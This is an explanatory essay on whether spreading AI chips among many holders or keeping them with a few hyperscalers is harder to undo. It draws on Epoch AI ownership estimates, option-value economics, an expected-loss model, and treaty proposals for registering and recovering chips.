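# Distributing or Concentrating AI Compute: Which Is Harder to Undo

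## What it means to distribute, concentrate and reverse

Compute is the computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI systems. Most of it is specialised chips in data centres, and a few very large companies own most of those chips. People in AI policy disagree about whether more parties should hold them, and part of the disagreement is about whether a wrong choice could be reversed. On one view, nobody could collect the chips again once they had spread among many holders, while a few holders could always share theirs later. On the other view, those few holders could make themselves impossible to dislodge. Both views are hard to judge without first knowing what would be distributed and what would count as taking it back.

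### What AI chips do

An AI model is, in practical terms, a very long list of numbers called weights. To train one, a developer starts with nearly random weights, then over and over runs data through the model, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. Each round takes a huge amount of simple arithmetic, and an AI chip can do many of these operations at once. To train a large model, the developer connects thousands of chips with fast cables so that they work as one machine.

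Running a finished model, called inference, uses the same kind of chip as training but takes far less computation per use. The weights no longer change, so the operator loads them into the chips' memory and the chips calculate a response to each input. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, says that a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that inference still takes up most of the world's AI compute because so many people use the models. A few scattered chips therefore can't train a frontier model from scratch, but they may be enough to run one that somebody else has trained.

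AI chips differ in performance, so a common unit is needed to compare stocks of them. The H100-equivalent expresses a stock as the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same performance. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second (a fast, low-precision kind of arithmetic) by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

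H100-equivalents are based on chip specifications, but real performance also depends on memory and on the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference, which means running models that carry out long tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents are therefore a fair guide to how much arithmetic somebody can do, but a rougher guide to how many AI systems they can keep running.

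### Custody, ownership and access

Suppose a university rents chips in the data centre of a hyperscaler, one of the few very large companies that own most data-centre compute. The university has access, meaning that it may run its own work on the chips. It does not have ownership, because someone else holds the legal title, or custody, because the chips sit in a building that the hyperscaler runs. When the lease ends, the university keeps only its results. Title and custody can also belong to different parties. Epoch notes that outside investors or the data centre's developer sometimes own part of the compute through a joint venture, and that a technology company may own a cluster outright but pledge it as collateral for a loan.

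Custody gives direct physical control over a chip, which the other two do not. Sastry and colleagues observe that whoever possesses a chip can generally stop others from using it, if necessary by disconnecting the network or the power. An owner without custody has to rely on contracts and courts.

"Distributing compute" can thus describe three different policies. A government that pays for universities to rent cloud capacity distributes access without moving any chips. Selling shares in a data centre distributes ownership, also without moving chips. Sending chips to many buildings under many operators distributes custody, and it is the only one of the three policies that forces anyone who wants the chips back to locate them first.

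A contract alone can also transfer access to a very large amount of compute without moving any chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes an agreement by the AI developer Anthropic to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents owned by its rival xAI.

Barnett wants governments to limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and promote cloud access instead, which would concentrate custody of the chips but distribute access to them. Someone who dislikes concentration might find this acceptable because anybody can rent, or might especially dislike it because every renter depends on the same few providers.

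### Who holds compute now

Ownership of AI compute is already concentrated and has become more so. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 63% of the world's AI compute in the first quarter of 2024 and 71% in the last quarter of 2025. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), while all Chinese companies together had just over 5%.

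Vendors had sold a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Not all of these were running, because chips take time to install. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running if installation lags sales by one quarter, and about 12 million if it lags by two.

Subtracting the chips of the five largest owners from the total leaves about 5.8 million H100-equivalents. This remainder includes chips held by specialised cloud companies such as CoreWeave, by xAI (now part of SpaceX) and by the Chinese companies, so it is not all spread among small owners. It also includes chips whose owners Epoch has not identified.

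Compute is distributed differently by use than by ownership. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the hardware they depend on. The table gives the median estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) for five leading developers, along with the companies that own most of the chips they use.

| Developer | Compute in use, end of 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
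|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX, partly with outside investors |

These medians add up to about 6.1 million, which is a little under two fifths of the operating stock assuming the shorter installation lag and about half assuming the longer one. In May 2026, Epoch judged from slightly earlier estimates that the five probably used less than half. The rest goes to other cloud customers, smaller developers, and uses such as choosing advertisements and posts for Google and Meta. Five companies own nearly three quarters of the compute, but its use is more spread out, largely because the owners rent much of it to others.

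What counts as "using" a chip can also be unclear. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) discusses chips on which a cloud company runs a developer's model for the cloud company's own customers. The developer may earn money from these chips without being able to switch them to its own research, so access can be partial.

Epoch AI estimates from customs and production records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The 10% is not directly comparable to the 5% figure for Chinese companies, which counts chips by owner rather than location.

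Epoch AI estimates these numbers from vendors' reported revenue, not from a public register of AI chips. It divides the revenue by estimated prices to get the number of chips, then allocates the chips among owners. Nvidia says its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI splits that half using analysts' estimates and checks the result against the customers' reported capital spending. It assigns Google's and Amazon's custom chips to the companies themselves, and Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a group. To express the uncertainty, it runs the calculation many times with inputs drawn from plausible ranges. Most of the resulting 90% intervals for chip sales span about a factor of two, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.

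The estimates can change substantially. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to about 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed volumes. The trend towards concentration among the five largest owners may not last, because Nvidia said that its other customers led its growth in the quarter to January 2026.

The ownership data also leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the researchers Grunewald and Fist that smugglers took more than 100,000 Nvidia chips to China in 2024. That is a small share of the world stock of 20 million, but smuggled chips would be the hardest to find for anyone trying to recover distributed compute, so the gap matters more for this question than its size suggests.

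### Four properties that make compute governable

The case for regulating AI through its hardware rests on how chips differ from the other things a developer needs. Sastry and colleagues identify four properties that compute has and that data, algorithms and trained models mostly lack.

Compute is *detectable*. A large AI cluster contains tens of thousands of chips and draws tens of megawatts. For example, 20,000 H100s need more than 25 megawatts before cooling. The buildings can cover several football fields and often show up on satellite images. However, an operator could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and an observer can't tell which models run in a building just by seeing it.

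Compute is *excludable*, meaning that whoever holds a chip can prevent others from using it. While one user occupies a chip, nobody else can use the same capacity. Algorithms are much harder to keep from others. The United States government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed.

Compute is also *quantifiable*, because inspectors can count chips and look up their specifications, but they can't measure a research team's talent this way. It also has a *concentrated supply chain*, in which a few companies dominate chip design, fabrication, and the lithography machines used in fabrication. A government that wants to know where new chips go can therefore start with very few factories. Barnett judges that tracking chips from the factory is considerably easier than tracing them after they are sold.

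Two of these properties, detectability and excludability, look less useful when the goal is reversal. Large clusters can be detected by their power draw, cooling plant and appearance in satellite images. Eight chips in an ordinary office can't be spotted in these ways, so distributing chips makes them harder to find and therefore harder to gather back. Excludability benefits whoever has custody, whether that is a regulator using its control of a data centre to keep out a dangerous user or a hyperscaler keeping out everybody else. Sastry and colleagues themselves list the concentration of power among the risks of governing AI through compute.

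### The two claims

The asymmetry claim is that distributing compute is hard to undo and concentrating it is easy to undo. To gather distributed chips back, an authority would have to find them and then persuade or force many holders, including some who had hidden their chips, to give them up or accept monitoring. To open up concentrated compute, a few known companies would have to sell, lease or hand over chips in known places. The claim implies that anyone unsure which arrangement is better should keep the chips concentrated for now. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, gives a recent and full statement of the first half. He asks whether governments could still impose a pause, that is, a halt or limit on training more capable systems. He has in mind a regime that would move every cluster above a certain size into monitored data centres, and he warns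 that widespread proliferation of AI hardware "might be effectively irreversible". The "might" is deliberate, since he also says that nobody knows how much proliferation would be too much, and he rates losing track of existing chips as difficult to reverse, one step short of almost impossible. The second half of the claim needs its own argument, which Barnett does not supply because he is writing about what governments could still restrain, not what they could later share out.

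The entrenchment claim is that holders of concentrated compute can make their position as permanent as any distribution. Compute gives them revenue, access to the most capable AI systems and, through those systems, political influence, all of which they can use to keep their position. Forethought raises a similar worry in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. A merged project could operate under checks, such as a rule that many companies may adapt its models and compete to sell access. Forethought objects that such checks would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to reverse than real competition between projects. In the worst case, a small group could seize permanent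 control. Another Forethought note, *AGI and World Government*, considers whether the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government if AI progress then sped up enough. Forethought presents both notes as rough work, and the first calls centralisation "probably net bad" while stressing how uncertain that is. The first note's reasoning is also about a single project with no Western rival, so the worry applies to five competing hyperscalers only to the extent that they act together or one of them pulls ahead of the rest.

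The asymmetry claim and the entrenchment claim are not exact opposites. The asymmetry claim says that one choice is harder to undo than the other, so it depends on how hard each is to undo. If the entrenchment claim is right, the asymmetry claim fails even if everything Barnett says about lost chips is true, because both choices would be hard to undo.

### What counts as a reversal

Reversing the distribution of compute can be compared with reversing its concentration on four measures: how much is undone, how fast, at what cost, and who decides.

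For gathering back, *how much* can mean the share of chips recovered or the number that stay unlocated or unmonitored, and the two can give very different impressions. Recovering 95% of 20 million H100-equivalents would still leave one million, not far below everything Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. For opening up, the amount depends on which of custody, ownership and access has moved. A hyperscaler that takes on a thousand new tenants has opened access without changing custody. Whether that reverses the concentration depends on what was wrong with it.

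*How fast* has to be judged against the time available. A recovery that takes two years is too slow for a pause that has to begin within months. Some steps are nearly instant, such as closing a cloud account. Physical moves take longer, even when everybody cooperates. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that its hardware took about three months to go from delivery to earning money, and later cut this to weeks. There is no comparable timetable for finding chips that somebody has hidden.

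*Cost* includes money, such as compensation to owners, as well as lost services, intrusion from inspections of private or military sites, and the risk of conflict with a state that refuses them. Barnett notes that if states do not trust the methods for monitoring chips, they may have to power the chips down and let inspectors from rival states check, losing the economic value of running AI models on them.

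The two claims differ most in *by whose decision* the change would be made. Gathering compute back requires many holders in many countries to agree or be coerced. Opening it up requires the agreement of only a few, but they have the most to lose from it. Much depends on whether a court or legislature can order the change and be obeyed. If a hyperscaler can open its data centres when it likes and nobody else can make it do so, only the hyperscaler still has that choice.

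## Why a choice that can be undone may be worth more

The advice to keep chips in few hands for now, because someone could share them out later, rests on an argument that economists first developed for wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked how a government should decide whether to develop such land when it doesn't yet know what the land would be worth untouched. The French economist Claude Henry reached much the same result that year. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, retells Arrow and Fisher's example of a virgin redwood forest that a government could keep for recreation or open to clear-cut logging. If the government waits, it can still log the forest next year, but it can't restore the forest after logging. Arrow and Fisher argue that if better information is coming, the government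 should lower its estimate of the benefits of logging to account for losing the option to preserve the forest.

### The value of finding out first

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a logging company offers 60 for the timber and, for a fee of 5, will hold the offer open for a year. The standing forest is equally likely to turn out to be worth 100 or nothing, and the government will learn which within the year.

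A government that ignores what it is about to learn compares the 60 it would get for the timber with the forest's average worth of 50, and logs at once. One that pays the fee and waits will keep the forest if it proves to be worth 100 and sell the timber for 60 if it doesn't. It gets 80 on average, or 75 after the fee, which is 15 more than it would get by logging at once. Both governments face the same odds and prices, so the second does better only because it can still act on what it learns.

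The news is worth 20, because a government that paid the fee but learned nothing would log at the end of the year and have 55, compared with 75 for one that learned. Economists call this amount the quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The literature on business investment uses a different "option value", which *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains is the net value of preserving, or 15 in the example. The two differ by the cost of waiting, so showing that concentrated compute "has option value" in the first sense does not show that it is the better choice. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the matching rule for a firm, which is that it should make an irreversible investment only when deferring it would cost more than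 the expected value of the information from waiting. With a fee above 20, the government should log now.

Information has value here only because it could change what the government does. If the forest would be worth either 100 or 70, the government would keep it either way and should pay nothing to find out which. Fisher later set out three conditions under which a reversible choice has this extra value, and Sunstein quotes them: the costs and benefits are uncertain, time will reduce the uncertainty, and at least one of the alternatives is irreversible.

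In the asymmetry claim, sending chips to many holders is like logging a forest, and keeping them in a few data centres is like leaving it standing. On that reading, all three conditions for option value hold, because nobody knows whether governments will need a pause, the next few years of AI development may show whether they do, and chips that have spread may be impossible to collect. But a government gets no option value from concentration if it would stick to its policy whatever it learned, or would learn only after it had to act, even if it could easily share the chips later.

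### When learning does not favour flexibility

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, showed that someone who expects to know more later should keep more choices open now in some problems but not in others. In his models, a person makes a first choice, receives a signal about the future, and then makes a second choice that the first may have limited. Epstein compares two signals, one of them more informative, meaning that everybody who could use it would do at least as well with it as with the other. He then asks whether a person who expects the more informative signal should make a more flexible first choice.

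When the first choice is all or nothing, expecting a better signal can only strengthen the case for staying flexible. The irreversible choice has the same expected value whichever signal is coming, since no decision remains for the signal to improve. The flexible choice can only gain from a better signal. So anyone who would stay flexible when expecting the poor signal would also stay flexible when expecting the good one.

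Epstein gets the same answer for a planner who can pave any share of some farmland now and more later, but can't unpave any. An extra acre left as farmland is useful if the planner later wants farms, and does no harm if the planner later wants roads, because it can still be paved then. A planner who expects better information later therefore paves less at the start.

His general test uses the marginal value of the first choice. Let J(x, b) be the best expected payoff available after a first choice x, given the person's beliefs b once the signal has arrived. The marginal value of x is how much J changes when x is slightly larger. Better information raises x if this marginal value is a convex function of b, which roughly means that its average goes up when beliefs spread further apart. Better information lowers x if the function is concave, and can raise or lower x if it is neither. For the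 farmland, the marginal value is the larger of zero and a linear function of beliefs, so it is convex.

Saving is different because the prospect of better information can lead people to save either more or less. Epstein considers someone who spends part of their wealth now, invests the rest, and later learns something about the return on a second investment. The information makes saved money more useful, which is a reason to save more, since spent money is gone. But it also improves the person's prospects, so they can worry less about the future and spend more today. Which effect is larger depends on how averse the person is to risk. In Epstein's model, people with a coefficient of relative risk aversion below 1 save more, those above 1 save less, and those at exactly 1 save the same amount.

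Suppose a firm must order machines before it gets news about prices, and hires workers afterwards. If workers can easily replace machines, the prospect of more informative news leads the firm to order fewer machines and rely on hiring. If they can't, the firm orders more machines, even though it can't take back the order. One explanation is that a firm without machines has little use for the news that its product will fetch a high price.

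A government can choose how much compute to distribute, so Epstein's first result, which covers all-or-nothing choices, isn't enough to defend the asymmetry claim. If spreading chips were like paving farmland, the prospect of learning would still favour holding back. But it could be more like the firm's machines. Universities and small companies may need chips before they can test models, find their dangers, or put a promising discovery to use. If so, distributing some now would make later information more valuable. A government that expects much better defences against misuse in two years might also accept more risk today, as the saver does.

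Later work narrowed but did not close the gap between the intuition and the theory. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about option value need changing when partial development is possible. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the case for flexibility holds more often than economists had recognised and that Epstein's test covers more problems. The case holds when a more flexible first choice makes information more valuable, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another.

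News that AI has become more dangerous, or that a few companies have become too powerful, would be more useful if chips were still concentrated rather than distributed, provided a public authority could then act on it. If only the chips' owners could act, concentration might make the same news less useful to everyone else.

### Irreversible losses on both sides

Only one of the choices in the redwood example is irreversible, but climate policy has something irreversible on both sides, and economists had difficulty applying Arrow and Fisher's argument to it. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, describes two opposite reasons for caution, both based on uncertainty and the prospect of learning. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for a long time, so a government that expects to learn more might emit less today. But money spent on pollution-control equipment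 can't be recovered, so the same government might invest less today in case the equipment turns out to be unnecessary.

The prospect of learning doesn't always call for stronger cuts in emissions now, although many economists had taken the forest result to mean that it does. In *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, Ulph and Ulph (1997) showed that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither Epstein's sufficient condition for greater caution nor his condition for less. His theorem therefore doesn't settle whether the prospect of learning justifies larger or smaller cuts. In the working-paper version, they also added uncertainty and learning to an existing numerical model of warming. For most parameter values, a government that expected better information should cut emissions less now than one that expected none.

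Being unable to undo a past action matters mainly when stopping further action wouldn't be enough. A government can reduce its future emissions even if it can't remove its past ones. The past emissions constrain it only if it later wants less gas in the air than it could get by stopping emissions altogether. Similarly, if a later government could get what it needed by stopping sales of new chips, its inability to recover the old ones would matter little. The asymmetry claim needs the stronger assumption that the government would have to recover chips already sold. Whether it would depends partly on how quickly old chips lose their importance.

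Sunstein states the problem most generally when he writes that we are often dealing with "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". For example, a country that burns less coal may build more nuclear plants, which carry lasting risks of their own. He also cautions that permanence alone proves little, since losing a wisdom tooth is permanent and nobody needs a special policy to prevent it. And there may be no sharp line between what can and can't be reversed, because people can undo many things if they spend enough. If chips are widely distributed, some will certainly never be recovered, and if a large owner holds them, some of the advantages it gains will be permanent. Comparing the two options also requires estimating how much harm would follow from each.

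Irreversible losses on opposite sides of a decision don't simply cancel out. Sunstein concludes that the irreversible losses from climate change justify the irreversible costs of investing more to combat it, because he judges the climate losses to be greater. An argument about compute must likewise consider how likely and how large each loss is, not just whether it is permanent.

### A model for compute

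A short formula can hold both kinds of loss. Suppose a government must choose now whether to distribute compute or concentrate it. If it distributes, there is a probability p that someone will later need to gather the chips back, for example to carry out a pause. The attempt succeeds with probability g, the recovery chance, and a failure costs L. The expected loss from distributing is therefore

p(1 − g)L.

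If the government concentrates compute instead, there is a probability r that someone will later need to open it up, for example because the holders have begun to abuse their position. This succeeds with probability o, the opening chance, and a failure costs M. The expected loss from concentrating is

r(1 − o)M.

Concentrating is better when the second amount is smaller than the first. The probabilities p and r don't have to add up to 1, because they belong to two different policies and either policy might never need reversing. L and M can be in any unit, as long as both use the same one.

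Suppose p and r are both 0.1, L and M are both 100, and g is 0.2. These values are illustrations, not estimates. Distributing then has an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.8 × 100 = 8. If the opening chance is 0.8, concentrating has an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = 2 and is clearly better. If the opening chance is only 0.1, its expected loss is 0.1 × 0.9 × 100 = 9, and distributing is slightly better.

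If neither policy could be reversed, each would have an expected loss of 10. The chance to gather chips back lowers that loss by 2, while the chance to open them up lowers it by 8 in the first case and 1 in the second. These reductions are the model's version of option value.

In this example concentrating wins whenever o is greater than g, which is the asymmetry claim in its simplest form. But that rule holds only because the stakes, pL and rM, are equal. In general, concentrating wins when

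o > 1 − (1 − g) × pL/rM.

If rM is twice pL, the opening chance has to exceed 0.6 for concentrating to have the lower expected loss. With o at 0.5, opening up would be more than twice as likely to succeed as gathering back, but concentrating would still have an expected loss of 10, against 8 for distributing. The next table gives the opening chance that concentration needs for several combinations of stakes and recovery chance.

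| Stakes of failing to open up, compared with failing to gather back (rM/pL) | Needed if g = 0.2 | Needed if g = 0.5 | Needed if g = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | any o | above 0 | above 0.60 |
| Equal | above 0.20 | above 0.50 | above 0.80 |
| Twice | above 0.60 | above 0.75 | above 0.90 |
| Five times | above 0.84 | above 0.90 | above 0.96 |

The top left cell matters as much as the bottom row. If failing to open up concentrated compute is half as bad as failing to gather back distributed compute, the expected loss from concentrating can never exceed 5, so concentrating beats distributing even if nobody could ever open the compute up. Even if the entrenchment claim is entirely right, someone who fears lost chips much more than lasting concentration still has a reason to concentrate, but they can't argue that concentration is easy to undo.

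People who agree on g and o can therefore still disagree about what to do. Barnett's worry about a pause that nobody can impose corresponds to a high pL, and Forethought's worst case, a permanent seizure of control, corresponds to a high rM. Better evidence about smuggled chips or broken-up companies would not by itself resolve their disagreement.

The formula leaves out everything that happens before a reversal becomes necessary. Distributed compute might bring early benefits such as more university research or more competition among developers, while concentrated compute might bring better security or cheaper operation. If B is the early benefit of distributing and C that of concentrating, the comparison is between p(1 − g)L − B and r(1 − o)M − C. In the example with o at 0.8, concentrating is ahead by 6, so distributing is better only if B exceeds C by more than 6. Early benefits given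 up by waiting are part of Bernanke's cost of deferring, which can outweigh the value of a real option if it is large enough.

The formula also includes no loss from reversal itself and allows only full success or failure. If a recall caused a loss K whenever it succeeded, the expected loss from distributing would rise by pgK, and a break-up that caused losses would add a similar term to the expected loss from concentrating. Partial success is harder to include because a recall that ends large training runs may still leave people able to run existing models, so g has no definite value until someone specifies what the recall has to prevent.

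### What the opening chance has to measure

The estimate of o should cover only the cases where opening up concentrated compute has become necessary, not how easily its owners could share it today. Those cases may be unusually hard. There is little reason to force open a data centre whose owner leases chips freely to rivals. The reason is much stronger if the owner has shut competitors out or used its AI systems to gain political influence, and such an owner is also more likely to resist. So o might be 0.8 across all imaginable situations but far lower in those where opening up is necessary. Something similar can happen with g, since the holders whose chips most need to be recovered may be the ones who have hidden them.

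The opening chance, o, may also fall as concentration grows or lasts. Suppose o starts at 0.8 and drops by 0.1 a year to 0.1 in the eighth year, and the need to open up is equally likely to arise in each of those years. The average o is then 0.45, which raises the expected loss from concentrating in the first example from 2 to 5.5, still below the 8 for distributing. If the stakes of failing to open up are doubled, the expected loss from concentrating becomes 11, and distributing is the better choice. If o had stayed at 0.8, that loss would have been 4, and concentrating would still have been better.

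A government could try to escape this by concentrating now and distributing before o has fallen too far. It would have to notice the fall in time and act while the holders were still weak enough to give way, perhaps before they had done anything obviously wrong. Unlike an investor with a stock option, a government that keeps compute concentrated has no known expiry date, and it may find out that its option has lapsed only when it tries to use it. The recovery chance can also change over time, as can L if the scattered chips become less important, so a fair comparison has to follow both policies over the same years.

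An option is also worth nothing to someone who can't exercise it. Sunstein describes a call option, the right to buy an asset at a fixed price before a fixed date. The buyer can rely on that right because a contract binds the seller. A government that leaves compute with a hyperscaler, hoping to open it up later, may have no comparable right. The hyperscaler may have little reason to share the compute voluntarily, because M can fall mostly on people outside the company, such as rivals without chips or citizens of another country.

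In the formula, o should therefore be the chance that somebody who wants the compute opened up can make that happen. For the same data centres, that chance may be close to 1 for the hyperscaler but 0.1 for a legislature whose orders the hyperscaler can delay or defeat. In the first example, an o of 0.1 gives the legislature an expected loss of 9 from concentrating the compute, slightly more than from letting the chips spread.

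## Finding and recovering chips after they have spread

The examples so far used an invented number for the recovery chance, g. A real estimate has to be based on how chips would be recovered in practice. Holders first declare what they have. An authority then searches for undeclared chips, sends inspectors to confirm what it finds, and moves the chips to a monitored site or disables them. The authority can lose chips at every step. Suppose it locates 95% of a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents and brings 95% of the located chips under control. It then controls about 90% of the stock. Almost 2 million chips remain outside its control, including 1 million that it never found and 950,000 that it found but couldn't secure.

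*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed plan for this work. Its draft treaty, to be led by the United States and China, would prohibit large training runs and put most AI chips under international monitoring. Barnett is one of the paper's four authors, and his later paper builds on the plan, so the two are not independent assessments. No government has tried a recall of this kind, so the figures for what a search could find are the judgments of people who have thought about the problem.

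### Declarations and records

Under the draft treaty, each government would have 120 days to compile a register of every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the links between them. Each government would update its register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before anybody moved chips.

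Inspectors can check the entries in a register, but they can't tell from it whether holders left anything out. Scher and colleagues expect some holders to refuse to take part and the American and Chinese governments to suspect each other of hiding chips. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say an outside verifier has to confirm what a country has declared and, as a separate task, establish that it has no large undeclared cluster. Barnett adds that a government that had honestly tracked down all its own chips would still have to convince its rivals that it had.

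To check declarations, an authority could collect several years of sales records from chip makers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. It could then look for buyers who declared nothing or too little. Scher and colleagues think that even secret government projects probably left a trace when they bought their chips. But a sales record doesn't show where a chip is now, and each resale adds another transaction to trace. Barnett points out that smuggled chips may have no formal records.

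A permanent registry would keep chips traceable after they have spread. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes that an international body register chip factories, the more powerful AI chips, and the data centres that hold them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding identity checks on buyers and location checks on chips after they are sold.

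A registry works best for chips that enter it at the factory. Chips already sold first require a census to establish who holds which chips and where. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe a process in which owners report their chips, inspectors visit and count them, and cameras or other devices then confirm that the chips stay where they are. Baker and colleagues call the existing stock a challenge for any such system, though they think verifiers could perhaps establish the locations and owners of many older chips.

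Once a register exists, inspectors don't have to visit every chip on it. If n chips are missing from their registered places and inspectors check a random fraction p of the register, the chance that they notice at least one missing chip is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Aarne and Petrie calculate that in factory testing, examining one device in a thousand gives a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. At the same rate of checking, inspectors would notice the loss of 5,000 chips more than 99% of the time, but the loss of 100 chips less than 10% of the time. Sampling is therefore reliable only against large diversions, and it doesn't reveal chips that were never registered.

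### Searching for undeclared clusters

An authority can look for undeclared compute by tracking chips or by searching for the buildings that house them. Scher and Thiergart expect tracking chips to be more reliable, since the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. Secret data centres may be hard to detect, and developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, so a search for very large buildings could miss a project spread over smaller ones.

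Large data centres can still be detected from outside. By Sastry and colleagues' figure for H100 power use, a cluster of 10,000 chips needs more than 12 megawatts before cooling, while a cluster of 16 needs about 20 kilowatts. The larger cluster needs a substation and heavy power lines, which show up on satellite images, and thermal cameras can pick up its heat. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors could visit aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use comparable amounts of power, to check that none has become a data centre. An unusual power reading is only a reason to visit. Inspectors can then establish whether the building contains chips and roughly how many, but finding out what the chips compute takes further monitoring.

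Scher and colleagues grade each search method at five cluster sizes, from 16 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, both for a government searching its own territory and for other countries checking on that government. The table summarizes their grades.

| Method | Very useful for a government searching at home | Very useful for other countries checking |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting | 16 and above | 16 and above |
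| Sales and supply-chain records | 1,000 and above | 16 and above |
| Inspections | 100 and above | 100 and above |
| Interviews and human intelligence | 100 and above | At no size, but some use at all |
| Satellite and aerial images | 10,000 and above | 10,000 and above |
| Electricity use | At no size, but some use from 10,000 | 10,000 and above |
| Black-market monitoring | 16 to 100 | 16 to 10,000 |
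| Offers of payment or storage | 16 to 100 | At no size, but some use at all |
| Whistleblowers | At no size, but some use at all | 16 and above |

A country can use satellite images and electricity data to look for chip clusters in another country without its permission, but both methods lose most of their usefulness as cluster size falls from 10,000 chips to 1,000. For clusters of 16 chips, every method that Scher and colleagues rate as very useful relies on documents, offers of payment, policing or informants. A government can use its own police and courts for this at home, but foreign inspectors can't, so they depend on the host government much more to find small clusters than to find large ones.

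Large projects are also more likely to produce informants. Baker and colleagues counted the people whom developers publicly credited with work on well-known models and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. A secret project of that size would need hundreds of people to stay silent. Running a model on a few chips takes far fewer people, and Baker and colleagues doubt that interviews and whistleblower programmes would reliably detect it. They also note that AI systems may take over some of this work, leaving fewer people who could report a violation.

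### Where to draw the line

The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 in 2025) follows from its limits on training. The treaty would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for runs of more than 10²². The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ to train its V3 model. Sixteen H100s running 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so they would reach 10²² in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. Someone with the largest cluster allowed without monitoring could therefore carry out a small run without approval, but a prohibited run would take too long to be practical.

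Scher and colleagues consider the small runs an acceptable risk as long as governments also restrict research that would make training more efficient. The limit also spares hobbyists, since very few individuals own that many chips. Their remaining reason is that a lower limit would be hard to enforce. They think clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and clusters of 10,000 are probably fairly easy. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think those below 100 may be quite difficult. So by their own estimates, the proposed limit is already in the range where clusters are hard to find, and they say it may have to fall to 8 chips.

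The timetable proposed for the treaty has authorities register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. Except for the largest clusters, these deadlines are close to the time a cluster of each size would need to complete a prohibited run, which is 12 days for 1,000 chips and 117 days for 100. The treaty's text, however, gives governments only 120 days to locate and consolidate every cluster above the limit. Judging by the timetable, governments would miss that deadline for clusters of between 16 and 100 chips.

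Baker and colleagues set a much higher threshold. They are concerned with clusters that have the power of thousands of high-end AI chips, even when the owner has spread the chips over many locations, and they say it may be practical to watch only the users of hundreds of thousands. They warn that a much lower threshold might be "impractically intrusive on consumer hardware". They also avoid defining the threshold by today's chips, because consumer products may have the computing power of today's industrial machines some years from now. Checking small users would also require more precise methods, since inspectors who rely on samples and approximate measurements may be unable to tell a small violation from statistical noise.

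The two thresholds differ by a factor of more than a hundred because they serve different purposes. Baker and colleagues want to verify rules on large-scale AI. They see a possible advantage in their methods being unable to reach small users, since this limits government overreach, but they concede that a frontier model might be dangerous even when run on a small scale. Scher and colleagues want to prevent anyone from having enough unmonitored chips to train a dangerous model, so they would have to lower their limit as training became more efficient. They acknowledge that ordinary computers could eventually matter as a result. They don't know whether anyone could monitor those computers, and they consider such monitoring morally undesirable in any case.

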